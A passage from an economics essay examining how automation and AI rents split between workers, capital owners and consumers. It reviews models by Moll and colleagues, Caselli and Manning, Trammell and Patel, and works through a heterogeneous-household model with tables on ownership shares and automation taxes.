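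In the example of the $30 job, the $5 saving goes to customers if every rival pays $30 and can buy the machine. If only one firm has the machine, its owners keep the $5. The worker loses $10 in both cases, and the other $5 of that loss goes towards the cost of the machine.

The number of firms paying the premium also matters. A licensing rule that makes a whole industry pay $30 raises the price of the product, so customers bear the cost and benefit when automation spreads. But suppose one profitable firm pays $30 because its workers bargained for a share of its profit, while its rivals pay $20. The rivals' costs hold the price down, so the premium comes out of the owners' profit. When this firm buys the $25 machine, its owners gain $5. Anyone can buy the machine, but rivals paying $20 have no use for it, so competition may never remove the gain. In that case, the owners have a lasting automation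 rent from a technology that makes society poorer.

In practice, both owners and buyers seem to benefit from automation. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* that when French manufacturers invested in modern equipment, their profits and sales rose and consumer prices fell, while wages did not change. These results don't show how much of the increase in profit had previously gone to workers as wages above the market rate.

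### Firms that pay their remaining workers more

Some of an adopting firm's gain can also go to the workers it keeps, either because they bargain for a share of the profit or because the firm has to raise pay in order to grow. *Beyond Skills* (Mileni Munari, 2025) models the second case. Workers in the model differ in how much they like each employer, for reasons such as the length of the commute, so a firm that wants 2 percent more workers of one kind has to raise their wage by about 1 percent. When automation lets a firm sell more, the firm has to raise pay to hire the extra workers it needs. Everyone of that kind in the firm gets the higher wage, including people who would have stayed for less, so they earn a worker rent.

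High-skill workers, whose tasks the machines don't take over, benefit from this growth. Low-skill workers benefit too, but they also lose tasks to machines, so their wages can rise or fall.

Mileni Munari applies the model to 18,234 French manufacturing firms between 2003 and 2019, of which 37 percent imported industrial robots at least once. More productive firms pay more and buy more robots, so comparing wages alone would be misleading. In the model, higher productivity raises a firm's demand for every input in the same proportion, while automation changes the mix. The study therefore looks at how high-skill pay changes relative to low-skill pay at firms that buy robots, together with the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers and capital per high-skill worker.

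These changes imply that automation reduced low-skill workers' share of tasks by about 13 percent, raised capital's share by about 31 percent, and cut unit costs by about 4.5 percent. Growth then raises wages by about 7 percent, but the loss of tasks lowers low-skill workers' wages by about 2.6 percent. As a result, high-skill workers at automating firms earn about 7 percent more than similar workers at other firms, and low-skill workers earn about 5 percent more.

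The low-skill result is fragile. The final calculation omits a term from the model's own wage formula, and including it lowers the two gains to about 6 and 4 percent. The calculation also uses a rise of 0.036 in the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers, whereas the strictest estimate in the draft's table is 0.013. With that estimate and the full formula, the high-skill gain shrinks to about 1 percent and low-skill workers lose slightly. In the direct wage comparison, low-skill workers' pay was also lower after their employer bought robots, by 1.2 percent with a standard error of 1.4. Mileni Munari argues that such comparisons make automation look better for wages than it is. The evidence for high-skill workers is stronger, since their pay rose by about 6 percent relative to that of their low-skill colleagues.

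Even if the gains are real, they do not account for displaced workers. The French payroll records identify a person only across two consecutive years, so the study cannot follow people after they leave a firm. A welder who loses a job to a robot drops out of the firm's wage figures, while the welders who stay may be earning more.

Dutch records do follow people who leave. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found that workers already employed at a firm when it automated lost 9 percent of a year's earnings over the next five years. The loss came from working fewer days, and it was larger for older workers and at smaller firms. The average includes workers who kept their jobs, so those who left probably lost much more. Mileni Munari also describes a Dutch study by Daron Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen, which found that robots harmed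 workers at competing firms that had not bought any. If the same happened in France, some of the apparent gain at automating firms comes from a fall in pay at the firms they were compared with.

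## How owners gain without monopoly

The machine cost c includes a normal return on the money invested in the machine. So far we have treated that return as fixed. But if all firms buy machines at once, they need more savings to fund the purchases, and savers may want a higher return to supply them.

In the ten-task example, suppose the whole $6 a task is the cost of capital, made up of a 6.5 percent return and 5 percent depreciation on about $52 worth of equipment. If the return rises to 7.2 percent, the cost per task, c, rises to about $6.37. Firms still compete the price down to cost, so none earns an automation rent. But buyers now save $14.54 a unit instead of $16, and the other $1.46 goes to whoever owns the equipment. Owners of capital in industries that have automated nothing also gain, because they can ask for the same return.

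### If savers supply capital at a fixed return

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, study the case in which this doesn't happen. They compare economies with better and worse technology, and assume that the interest rate is the same in both. If markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, wages and the cost of capital use up the whole value of what firms produce. With one kind of worker and one kind of good,

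total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital.

Better technology lets the same workers and machines produce more. Firms may respond by adding machines, but the last one added brings in only what it costs, so the additions take nothing from wages. The whole gain therefore goes to workers, even if the technology replaces them in many tasks. Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, explains that the gains go to labour because it is the only input in fixed supply.

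Caselli and Manning prove that, even with many kinds of workers and goods, at least one group of workers must gain from new technology. The average wage must also rise if the price of investment goods, such as machines, does not rise relative to the price of consumer goods. If that relative price does rise, the people who already own machines could take the gain. In one example, new technology makes each machine far more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. Machines become more expensive, and the average wage can fall.

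Investment goods have mostly become cheaper relative to consumer goods, but computing for AI may be an exception. In a June 2026 interview with two economists, Patel said that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out.

Caselli and Manning show that if people can move freely between occupations, relative wages stay fixed, so every group of workers gains and not only the average worker. Manning finds some support for this in US data for 1980–2012, when employment in different occupations changed enormously but relative wages changed little. This describes careers over decades, though, so older workers, such as a 55-year-old welder, would benefit little.

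Wages can fall if markups rise, if the gains go to another scarce input, such as a rare mineral that robots need, or if the interest rate rises. Caselli and Manning treat a rising interest rate as hypothetical, because they see no particular reason why technology would make people less patient.

### If savers want more

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) gives a reason for the return to rise even though nobody's patience changes. In its model, people build up wealth by saving and sometimes lose all of it, which can represent a failed business, an heir who spends the fortune, or a death that leaves nothing to the next generation. Some people are therefore always starting again from wages alone, and the economy keeps its capital only if other savers replace what they lose.

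Let r be the return on wealth and ρ the return at which a household would neither build up wealth nor run it down. Let θ measure how strongly households prefer steady spending over time, and d the yearly chance of losing everything. Households increase their wealth, counting the present value of their future wages, at a rate of (r − ρ)/θ a year. The capital stock is steady when these additions equal the losses:

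[(r − ρ)/θ] × (capital + yearly wages/r) = d × capital.

Rearranging gives

r = ρ + d × θ × s,

where s is the net capital share, the fraction of income that goes to capital after depreciation. Automation raises s, so it raises r. If capital matters more relative to wages, households have to build up wealth faster, and they do so only for a higher return. With Moll and colleagues' values of 2 for θ and 4.5 percent for d, a ten-point rise in s raises the return by 0.9 percentage points. If d is zero, the return always goes back to ρ, as in the benchmark. Automation then raises it only until investment catches up.

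The same process determines how unequal wealth becomes. Most households suffer a loss before they get very rich, but a few go for decades without one, and a higher return makes their fortunes grow faster. The fraction of households with more than x times the wealth they started with (again counting future wages) is x^(−1/s). Economists call this a Pareto distribution and measure the thickness of its top by the tail index, which here is

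tail index = (r − ρ) / (d × θ) = s.

The numerator is the extra return that lets fortunes grow. In the denominator, d represents the breakup of fortunes, and a high θ means households spend more of the extra return now instead of reinvesting it. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the share of households with more than ten times their starting wealth from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,150.

A higher return on capital can increase inequality by changing who owns the capital. This effect can be much larger than the more familiar one, in which a higher capital share increases inequality because the rich own most of the capital. Moll and colleagues calculate that in 1980 the richest 1 percent by income received about 15.3 percent of US capital income and 8.3 percent of labour income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would therefore have raised their share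 of total income by only 0.07 points. Their share rose from 10 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2012.

### Who holds the wealth in the model

Real fortunes are far more concentrated than this simple version predicts, so Moll and colleagues add risk and restrict who can invest. Only 6.6 percent of households can own business capital, and they come equally from every skill group. Everyone else can hold only safe bonds. Each investor's yearly return varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. When s is small, the tail index becomes approximately

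(s/2) × [1 + √(1 + 2v²/(d × χ²))],

where v is the standard deviation of returns and χ the fraction of households that can invest. With these values it is about 4.4 times s, so a net capital share of 0.15 gives a tail index of 0.66. Much of the inequality in the model therefore comes from the assumption that a small group holds all the risky capital.

The model assumes that a household's saving rule doesn't depend on how rich it is. If high earners save a larger share of their pay, automation that raises their pay also increases the supply of savings, which holds the return down. Moll and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

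For the United States, they assume that automation caused the whole fall in labour's share of income between 1980 and 2014 and that machines are 30 percent cheaper than the workers they replace. They hold everything else at its 1980 level and compare the economy before automation with the one it eventually settles into. The return gap is investors' return minus the return they would need for their wealth to grow only as fast as the economy. The last row applies the tail index to the whole income distribution, as Moll and colleagues do when they work back from top income shares to the index:

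| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income, before depreciation | 34.5% | 42.8% |
| Return gap | 4.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Tail index for income | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Implied income share of the top 0.1 percent | 4% | 9% |

The model of Moll and colleagues produces roughly 70 percent of the rise in the tail index seen in the data. In the model, total income falls by 5 to 10 percent for households below the median and rises by about 55 percent for the top 0.1 percent. Real wages fall by 10 percent for workers at the 25th percentile of pay and rise by 7 percent at the 95th. When they instead let savers supply capital at a fixed return, incomes rise by 10 to 18 percent at every level.

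Such a small change in the return can cancel the gain in wages because the productivity gain is small too. In a competitive economy,

productivity growth = labour's share × wage growth + capital's share × growth in the cost of capital.

In a simpler version of the calibration, automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent. If the cost of capital stayed the same, the average wage would rise by 2.5/0.655, or 3.8 percent. But capital costs 11.5 percent of its value a year, including depreciation, and a rise to about 12.3 percent would be enough to cancel that gain. The average wage ends up about 1 percent lower.

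These results show only what automation could have done. Moll and colleagues admit that the model takes far too long to reach its new level of inequality. Wages also contributed more to top incomes in the data than in the model. Capital income contributed an estimated 30 to 70 percent of income growth at the very top, depending on the data and on how much of business owners' income counts as pay for their work.

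The disagreement with Caselli and Manning is about how much more people save when returns rise. Moll and colleagues assume that savers would eventually supply about 50 percent more capital for each extra percentage point of return, which they call conservative because much of the evidence suggests a weaker response. Caselli and Manning assume a perfectly flat supply of savings, meaning that savers would supply any amount of capital at the same return. This seems less likely for the world as a whole. It may suit a small country that can borrow abroad at a given interest rate, but then some of the return on the new machines goes to foreigners.

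### Higher returns for the rich

Investors in these models differ only by luck, but in reality some households also earn persistently higher returns than others. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) models these differences using estimates by Andreas Fagereng and colleagues. In the model, yearly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between households, and those who do well one year tend to do well the next. These differences alone give the richest 1 percent about 24 percent of the wealth, and they affect inequality in the simulations more than wealth tax avoidance does.

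Small differences in rates of return compound. If one family has $100,000 earning 5 percent a year and another has $10 million earning 7 percent, and both reinvest everything, the second family starts out 100 times as rich and is about 257 times as rich after 50 years.

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that this process tends to increase inequality without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can do all work. When production needs people, extra capital eventually has too few workers to use it, so returns fall and wages rise, which limits inequality. If robots can do the work, more robots remain useful however many there are, and this limit disappears.

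The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. By one estimate, if all income came from capital and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63. If the rich instead saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

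Trammell and Patel expect the rich to go on earning more because some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can justify, such as the cost of investigating a company. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and ordinary savers can rarely buy into them directly. AI could narrow the gap by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

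Some of the high returns on private companies compensate investors for the risk of failure, and some are profit from exclusive technology, which would be a rent. Access to private markets partly determines who receives such rents, so the concentration that Trammell and Patel describe could come from both rents and ordinary returns.

### Objections to the forecast

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. That would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital grew without limit. Capital grows without limit only if the next machine always earns more than depreciation plus the return that savers require, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress raises this threshold by making equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year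 and savers want 3 percent, the next machine must always earn 33 percent a year. If earnings ever drop below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but a much weaker one to the claim about concentration. Albrecht measures inequality by the split between labour and capital, which he calls a big assumption, and his model doesn't include differences in returns between households. If capital received 80 percent of income and the rich earned higher returns, wealth could still become far more concentrated than it is today.

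Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argued in the interview with Patel that people may go on paying for services because a person provides them. In one of his experiments, people valued a unique art print much more highly when they believed a person rather than AI had made it. If people get enough of what machines make and spend the rest of their money on human services, labour keeps a large share of income and the return on capital falls. Trammell agreed that capital's share could rise or fall, but pointed out that people who never tire of what capital can provide have more reason to save. They would eventually own most of the wealth, and their spending would then determine capital's share.

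Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the conclusion follows from the assumptions but finds the assumptions absurd. They require that people keep control of AI systems that are better than them at everything, and that the law keep protecting property on any scale. Ben Thompson raises a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Mowshowitz also questions whether extreme inequality would matter in itself if a small tax could make everyone rich, though he worries about the power that great wealth brings.

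None of these objections helps households with nothing to invest. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### Return, profit or something uncounted

Owners' income can rise because they earn rents, because each dollar of capital earns more, or because they have more capital. National accounts don't separate these three sources. Economists usually subtract wages and an estimated cost of capital from output, as Barkai does, and then have to explain what is left.

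The firm with the laptops shows how much depends on that explanation. Barkai counts as pure profit the $67,300 it had left after a 5 percent return on its $950,000 of assets. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), consider two alternatives. Applied to this firm, the three explanations are:

| Explanation | What would have to be true | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|
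| Pure profit | Investors require 5 percent, and the firm has no other assets | $67,300 |
| Uncounted capital | The firm has another $1.35 million in software and designs, also earning 5 percent | $0 |
| A higher required return | Investors require about 12.1 percent | $0 |

The second row assumes that the firm spends just enough each year to keep its software and designs up to date.

Barkai finds that labour's share and capital's share of income both fell in US nonfinancial corporations over the three decades to 2014, so the share of pure profit rose. Karabarbounis and Neiman are sceptical because, when they count all income left after labour and measured capital costs as profit, it moves closely in the opposite direction to interest rates and is higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years. Uncounted capital could plausibly explain this leftover income in recent decades, but in the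 1960s it would have had to make up more than half of all capital. They think the most promising explanation is that investors require a different return from the one bond markets suggest, though they accept that this difference still needs explaining.

The required return matters because the capital stock is large. If capital is worth three years of output, as in Moll and colleagues' calibration, each percentage point change in the required return shifts 3 percent of national income between normal return and pure profit. They report that the safe interest rate fell by about 3 points between 1960 and 2020. If the return investors required on business capital fell by as much, about 9 percent of income shifted from normal return to pure profit. No income shifted if investors wanted enough extra compensation for risk to offset the fall in the safe rate.

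Moll and colleagues' model gives a reason for the second possibility. In the model, automation leads investors to hold more risky capital, which widens the gap between its return and the safe rate even when no firm charges a markup. A calculation based on bond rates would record that gap as profit. Moll and colleagues also estimate that the return on US business capital has risen by 1 to 2 percentage points since 1970. They measure this return as all the income left after wages, taxes and depreciation, divided by the value of the capital, so their estimate makes the opposite error and counts any pure profit as return. They also show that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would affect returns and top wealth in the same way as automation, so the cause can't be determined from the rise in returns alone.

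Matthew Rognlie raised a different problem in 2014 and 2015, which is that capital's gross share includes depreciation. A machine that earns 33 percent of its value in a year but loses 30 percent to depreciation gives its owner only 3 percent. Describing Rognlie's findings, Wossnig notes that much of the rise in capital's share that remains after subtracting depreciation comes from housing and markups. Housing rents, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, have little to do with robots or software.

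### What labour's share can show

Labour's share of income in US nonfinancial corporations fell from 65.5 percent in 1980 to 57.2 percent in 2014, according to the official series, which excludes most housing. Moll and colleagues' calibration reproduces that fall of about 8 points without any pure profit. Capital worth 3 years of output and costing 11.5 percent a year receives 34.5 percent of income. If it grows to 3.45 years of output and its annual cost rises to 12.4 percent, its share rises to 42.8 percent. So even if automation caused the whole fall in labour's share, automation rents could have been zero.

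Rents can also grow by more than labour's share falls. In Barkai's estimates, profit's share did so because capital's share fell too. Rents can grow even while labour's share stays the same, if they replace what used to be a normal return on capital.

Economists don't agree that labour's share has fallen. In June 2026 Patel put it at about 60 percent for the whole economy, and Imas cited a paper that finds no fall when the accounting rules are held constant. Imas also said researchers could find little sign of AI in US employment data. Any recent movement in the share is therefore weak evidence about AI, and weaker still about the rents it brings. To measure those rents, economists would need to know what a task costs an adopting firm with and without the technology, whether its rivals can buy the same technology, and how far the firm's prices have fallen.

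## How a rent reaches rich and poor households in a complete model

How much of a rent reaches a poor household depends on how far firms automate, what happens to pay, how people save in response and who owns the firms, and each of these affects the others. Bayraktar combines them in one model of an economy where households differ in skill and wealth. In the main scenario, automation makes every group of households spend less, including the richest, and the rent is far too small to make up for it. Both results depend heavily on the scenario's assumptions, and the way the model defines a rent creates a separate problem.

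### The rent and the return

Firms in the model use capital and task services to make a single good. Task services are all the work that goes into production, whether people or machines do it, and paid work is the part that people do for a wage. Since the maker of the good pays w for either kind, the rent of those who own the automation is

rent = w × (task services − paid work) − real automation cost − automation tax.

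Households in the country receive a fraction of it, the domestic ownership share, which they divide in proportion to their wealth. Each unit of wealth therefore earns

household return = return on capital + (domestic ownership share × rent) / capital stock.

The last term is the dividend yield. The baseline has no tax and a domestic ownership share of 45 percent. Bayraktar distinguishes this figure from the percentage of households that own shares. The other 55 percent includes money that goes to foreign owners, managers and suppliers, as well as money that firms retain. In the model's accounts, all of this money leaves the economy, although in reality much of it would stay.

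An index, a, measures how far firms automate, and the real cost of automating is 0.01a + 0.26a². Firms in the baseline choose an index of 0.526, which is not a share of jobs. At that level output is 1.088 per household, and the rent works out as follows:

| Item | Amount per household |
|---|---|
| Task services | 0.659 |
| Paid work | 0.565 |
| Wage per unit (w) | 1.056 |
| Gross saving | 0.100 |
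| Real automation cost | 0.077 |
| Net rent | 0.023 |
| Part that goes to domestic households | 0.010 |
| Part that goes to everyone else | 0.013 |

A unit of automated work saves a wage of 1.056 and has an average machine cost, c, of about 0.815. The owners keep the difference, which is 23 percent of the wage, but they earn it on only 0.095 units of work.

Less than half of the gross saving comes from replacing low-skilled workers. The larger part, 0.055 of the 0.100, arises because a high-skilled worker contributes 34 percent more to production but does only 20 percent more paid work, and the owners collect the difference. For every 100 units of work that a low-skilled person did before automation, that person now does 19, machines do 8, and the remaining 73 are no longer done. This is odd compared with the bicycle workshop, where the robot made every weld that the welders used to make.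 The model also assumes a general productivity gain of about 10 percent, which may make up for some of the missing work, but output still falls from 1.399 per household without automation to 1.088 with it.

### Saving without insurance

A household's skill changes at random, so it may earn a high-skilled wage for a while and then a low-skilled one. It cannot insure against this or borrow, so it saves in good spells and lives partly on its savings in bad ones. In *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, these savings act as a buffer, but they work less well and require giving up more spending when low income tends to persist. If every change in income is permanent, impatient people who cannot borrow are best off spending everything they earn.

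Bayraktar computes this with a method from *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics* (Achdou, Han and colleagues, 2022), which reduces models of this type to a system of differential equations. One equation gives the best level of spending for a household with a given skill and wealth, and another tracks how many households have each combination. The computer then searches for the return at which households want to hold exactly as much capital as firms want to use. In Bayraktar's results, poor low-skilled households spend about 28 cents of an extra dollar of wealth, and rich high-skilled ones about 14 cents.

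Automation makes spells of low-skilled work much worse. Without it, a high-skilled worker earns 1.119 and a low-skilled worker 0.671. In the baseline, which includes automation, they earn 1.586 and 0.147, so a low-skilled worker earns less than a tenth as much as a high-skilled one. The model also assumes that automation makes it harder to move up to high-skilled work and easier to move down from it. The average low-skilled spell therefore lengthens from two periods to about three, and the average high-skilled spell shortens from two to about 1.3.

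Households respond by saving even when the return on capital is close to zero, as in the baseline, where it drops from 13.8 percent a period to 0.1 percent. The drop comes mostly from depreciation, which rises from 6 to 19 percent because Bayraktar assumes that automation makes older equipment obsolete. Before depreciation, the return falls only from 19.8 to 19.2 percent. If households could insure themselves, they would let the capital stock shrink until it earned about 15 percent again, the rate at which they discount the future. Uninsured households hold about two and a half times as much capital as insured ones would at the same level of automation.

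This is an unusually strong motive to save. Replacing worn-out and obsolete capital takes 36 percent of output in the baseline, and would take 20 percent if households could insure themselves, so the lack of insurance adds 16 percentage points to the saving rate. Aiyagari (1993), whose framework the model follows, found in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* that the lack of insurance adds less than 3 points at plausible parameters. In Bayraktar's economy without automation, it adds less than 1 point.

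### Gains and losses by skill and wealth

The table splits each group's change in income into pay, the ordinary return on capital and the dividend from automation rents, with the group's wealth held at its level in the automated economy. The last two columns show how much households with that skill and wealth spend in each economy.

| Group | Share of households | Wealth | Change in pay | Change in return on capital | Rent dividend | Spending without automation | Spending with automation |
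|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled, low wealth | 35% | 0.56 | −0.524 | −0.077 | +0.003 | 0.822 | 0.287 |
| Low-skilled, middle | 17% | 2.07 | −0.524 | −0.284 | +0.010 | 1.111 | 0.568 |
| Low-skilled, high wealth | 17% | 3.89 | −0.524 | −0.534 | +0.020 | 1.387 | 0.825 |
| High-skilled, low wealth | 8% | 0.75 | +0.467 | −0.103 | +0.004 | 1.055 | 0.595 |
| High-skilled, middle | 8% | 2.10 | +0.467 | −0.288 | +0.011 | 1.268 | 0.811 |
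| High-skilled, high wealth | 15% | 4.17 | +0.467 | −0.573 | +0.021 | 1.576 | 1.084 |

For the poorest group, the dividend replaces about 0.5% of the lost pay. If a unit were worth $100,000, a household in this group would lose about $52,000 in wages and receive about $280 from the rent.

Rich households receive more of the rent but lose far more through the fall in the ordinary return. Their total return on wealth, dividend included, drops from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. A rich high-skilled household loses 0.573 from the lower ordinary return, more than its pay rise and dividend combined. A high-skilled household with little wealth has an income about 0.37 higher than before, yet it spends 44 percent less because its period of high income will probably end soon and it needs savings for afterward.

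In Moll and colleagues' model, automation benefits owners by raising the return on their wealth. In the baseline here, that return nearly vanishes, so owners do not get rich at workers' expense.

Consumption per household falls from 1.246 to 0.609 in the model because the economy produces less and uses more of its output to replace equipment. Everything produced is still sold. Bayraktar first titled the paper *The Demand Externality of Automation*, reasoning that each firm ignores the spending it destroys by cutting wages, but writes in the later version that the fall in consumption should not be put down to a lack of demand alone.

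### Owning more of the rent, or dividing it differently

One might expect a country to do much better if its own residents owned the automating firms. Bayraktar varies the domestic ownership share and solves the whole model again each time:

| Domestic ownership share | Automation index | Capital | Return on capital | Dividend yield | Household return | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
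| 0% | 0.523 | 1.993 | 0.45% | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.602 |
| 15% | 0.524 | 2.007 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.50% | 0.604 |
| 30% | 0.525 | 2.022 | 0.22% | 0.34% | 0.55% | 0.607 |
| 45% | 0.526 | 2.036 | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.609 |
| 60% | 0.527 | 2.050 | −0.02% | 0.67% | 0.65% | 0.611 |

Increasing domestic ownership from zero to 60 percent raises consumption by 1.5 percent. The dividend yield rises by 0.67 percentage points, but the household return rises by only 0.2 points, because households save more when wealth pays a dividend and the extra capital earns less.

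In this model, making ownership more domestic does not benefit low-skilled people who own nothing. A household with no wealth receives no dividend at any ownership share. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, more capital raises the wage w by about 1 percent, but firms also automate slightly more, which cancels out the gain by removing about 1 percent of the paid work that low-skilled people still do.

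How domestic owners divide the rent among themselves is a separate matter. The next table takes the baseline rent of 0.023 as given and shows what three households would receive under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | No wealth | Wealth of 0.56 | Wealth of 4.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% domestic, in proportion to wealth | 0 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 100% domestic, in proportion to wealth | 0 | 0.006 | 0.047 |
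| 45% domestic, equal shares | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100% domestic, equal shares | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

A poor household would gain more from an equal share of the 45 percent of the rent that already stays in the country than from bringing all the rent home and dividing it according to wealth. Even the most generous arrangement would replace only about 4 percent of a low-skilled worker's lost pay, because the wage bill falls by 0.298 per household and the rent is only 0.023.

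The model probably overstates how much of the rent poor households receive under current ownership. In the baseline, the poorest low-skilled households are 35 percent of the population and receive about 10 percent of the domestic rent, but actual share ownership in the United States is much more concentrated than that.

Local ownership can also fail for a different reason, which Banerjee and Wang (2026) work out in *The Reverse Big Push* for a region whose service firms sell largely to local people. Each firm either keeps a team of specialists on a fixed payroll or replaces it with AI that it rents, by use, from a supplier elsewhere. Suppose a firm with a team pays $40 in wages and 10 cents of each dollar of sales in AI fees, while an automated firm pays no wages and 50 cents of each dollar in fees. Outside clients spend $70 at each firm, residents own all the firms and spend half their income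 on the firms' services, and people who lose their jobs find no other local work. If every firm keeps its team, each sells $127 of services and makes a profit of about $75. If every firm automates, each sells $93 and earns $47. Yet a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn only $44, so the region stays automated.

In this example, residents receive all the profit of the firms that adopt AI, but those firms still pay half of each sales dollar to the AI supplier, and owning the firms gives residents no claim on that payment. Banerjee and Wang show that the trap can occur at any level of local ownership, and that more local ownership can widen the range of technologies for which both outcomes are possible.

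### Taxes and rebates

Bayraktar also models a government that taxes each unit of the automation index, loses 15 percent of the revenue in collection and returns the rest in equal amounts. The welfare gain below is the permanent percentage increase in consumption that would make households in the untaxed economy as well off as they are with the tax.

| Tax rate | Automation index | Consumption | Revenue | Rebate | Average welfare gain |
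|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.609 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.763 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 41% |
| 0.20 | 0.284 | 0.891 | 0.057 | 0.048 | 74% |
| 0.589 | 0 | 1.246 | 0 | 0 | 156% |

At a tax rate of 0.20, consumption is 0.282 higher than without the tax, but households get back only 0.048 in rebates. Nearly all of the gain comes from less automation, because automation makes this economy poorer. By this measure, the best tax stops firms from automating altogether, so it raises no revenue. A government would prefer the rate of 0.20 only if it thought revenue of 0.057 was worth giving up a welfare gain of about 83 percentage points.

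A modest tax takes almost all of the rent. At a rate of 0.10, the rent before tax is about 0.040 and the tax bill is 0.039. Dividends to domestic households fall below 0.0002. Firms keep automating anyway because of how the model describes their choice.

The rebate rule matters less than the tax rate, but it affects who benefits. At a tax rate of 0.10, equal rebates give an average welfare gain of 41 percent, and rebates in proportion to pay or total income give 34 percent. At a tax rate of 0.20, Bayraktar also tries a rule that favours households with little wealth and low pay. The poorest low-skilled group receives 0.112 per household instead of 0.048, and the richest high-skilled group receives 0.004. The poorest group would spend about 0.032 of its rebate straight away, compared with 0.014 under equal rebates. These households also benefit from less automation, which roughly doubles low-skilled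 pay, to about 0.29.

Total consumption under this rule is 0.899, barely above the 0.891 that equal rebates produce at the same tax rate. Even that difference is doubtful, because given the reported capital stock and level of automation, the economy would be using about 1 percent more output than it makes. The average welfare gain is 74 percent under both rules, which is surprising because one of them directs most of the money to people who need it more.

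### When automation makes the economy richer

The optimistic scenario keeps the model and the 45 percent domestic ownership share, but assumes that automation raises productivity more, replaces less low-skilled work, helps high-skilled workers more and makes hardly any equipment obsolete. It also makes automation much more expensive, so firms stop short of full automation and choose an index of 0.427.

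| | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.399 | 2.012 |
| Capital | 2.540 | 4.144 |
| Wage bill | 0.895 | 1.055 |
| Total consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 |
| Consumption of low-skilled households with little wealth | 0.844 | 0.702 |
| Consumption of high-skilled households with little wealth | 1.051 | 1.129 |

Total consumption rises by 18 percent, but falls by 17 percent for low-skilled households with wealth of no more than 1.20. Low-skilled pay drops from 0.671 to 0.496, and their average wealth of 0.59 earns too little to make up the loss. A tax that stopped automation would protect these households but give up the 18 percent gain in total consumption. The extra output would be enough to compensate them and still leave others better off, but the model has no mechanism for doing so without a government.

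The rent is negative in this economy, so owners don't gain from it despite holding far more capital. The gross saving is 0.232 and the real automation cost is 0.278, so automating loses 0.046 per household. The dividend yield is about −0.5 percent. Bayraktar lists broad domestic ownership of rents among the conditions that favour the optimistic outcome, but with these numbers a higher domestic share would make households a little poorer, because they would bear more of the loss.

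### Why firms automate at a loss

The explanation seems to be that the firm maximises something different from what its owners receive. When a firm in the model decides how far to automate, it takes wages and its capital as given and counts all the extra output from higher productivity as its own gain. The rent equation does not include this gain. Competition passes general productivity gains on to wages and the return on capital, so the owners of the automation do not receive them.

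Each firm would be right if it alone automated, like the lone adopter with cheaper machines and many rivals. When all the firms automate, the gain goes to others and the firms still bear the cost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a related effect in their layoff model, where more productive AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximise their joint profit.

The item is large. In the baseline, it accounts for 69 percent of what the firm thinks it gains from the last unit of automation, and in the optimistic scenario for 62 percent. Leaving it out, and holding wages and the numbers of skilled and unskilled people at their final values, gives the level of automation at which the rent would be highest:

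| Scenario | Index that firms choose | Resulting rent | Index with the highest rent | Highest rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.526 | 0.023 | about 0.27 | 0.051 |
| Optimistic | 0.427 | −0.046 | about 0.18 | 0.057 |

In both scenarios, firms automate at least roughly twice as much as their owners should want. This is also why the rent before tax rose when the government taxed automation.

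A permanent negative rent makes little sense, although firms may well accept losses for a time, each hoping to get ahead of the others. Owners who lost money on automated services every year would close them or use their capital for something else until those who remained broke even, but the model doesn't allow owners to exit.

The model also doesn't allow newcomers to enter. No firm in it charges a markup, so the rent exists only because an automated unit of work costs 0.815 on average and sells for 1.056. Open entry would compete that gap away, so something must keep newcomers out, but the model doesn't specify what.

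If entry were open and the whole baseline rent of 0.023 reached buyers through lower prices, in proportion to their spending, the poorest low-skilled group would gain roughly 0.011 per household, nearly four times its dividend. That is still only about 2 percent of its lost pay, but it suggests that households with few assets could gain more from competition than from a larger domestic ownership share.

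### How far to trust the numbers

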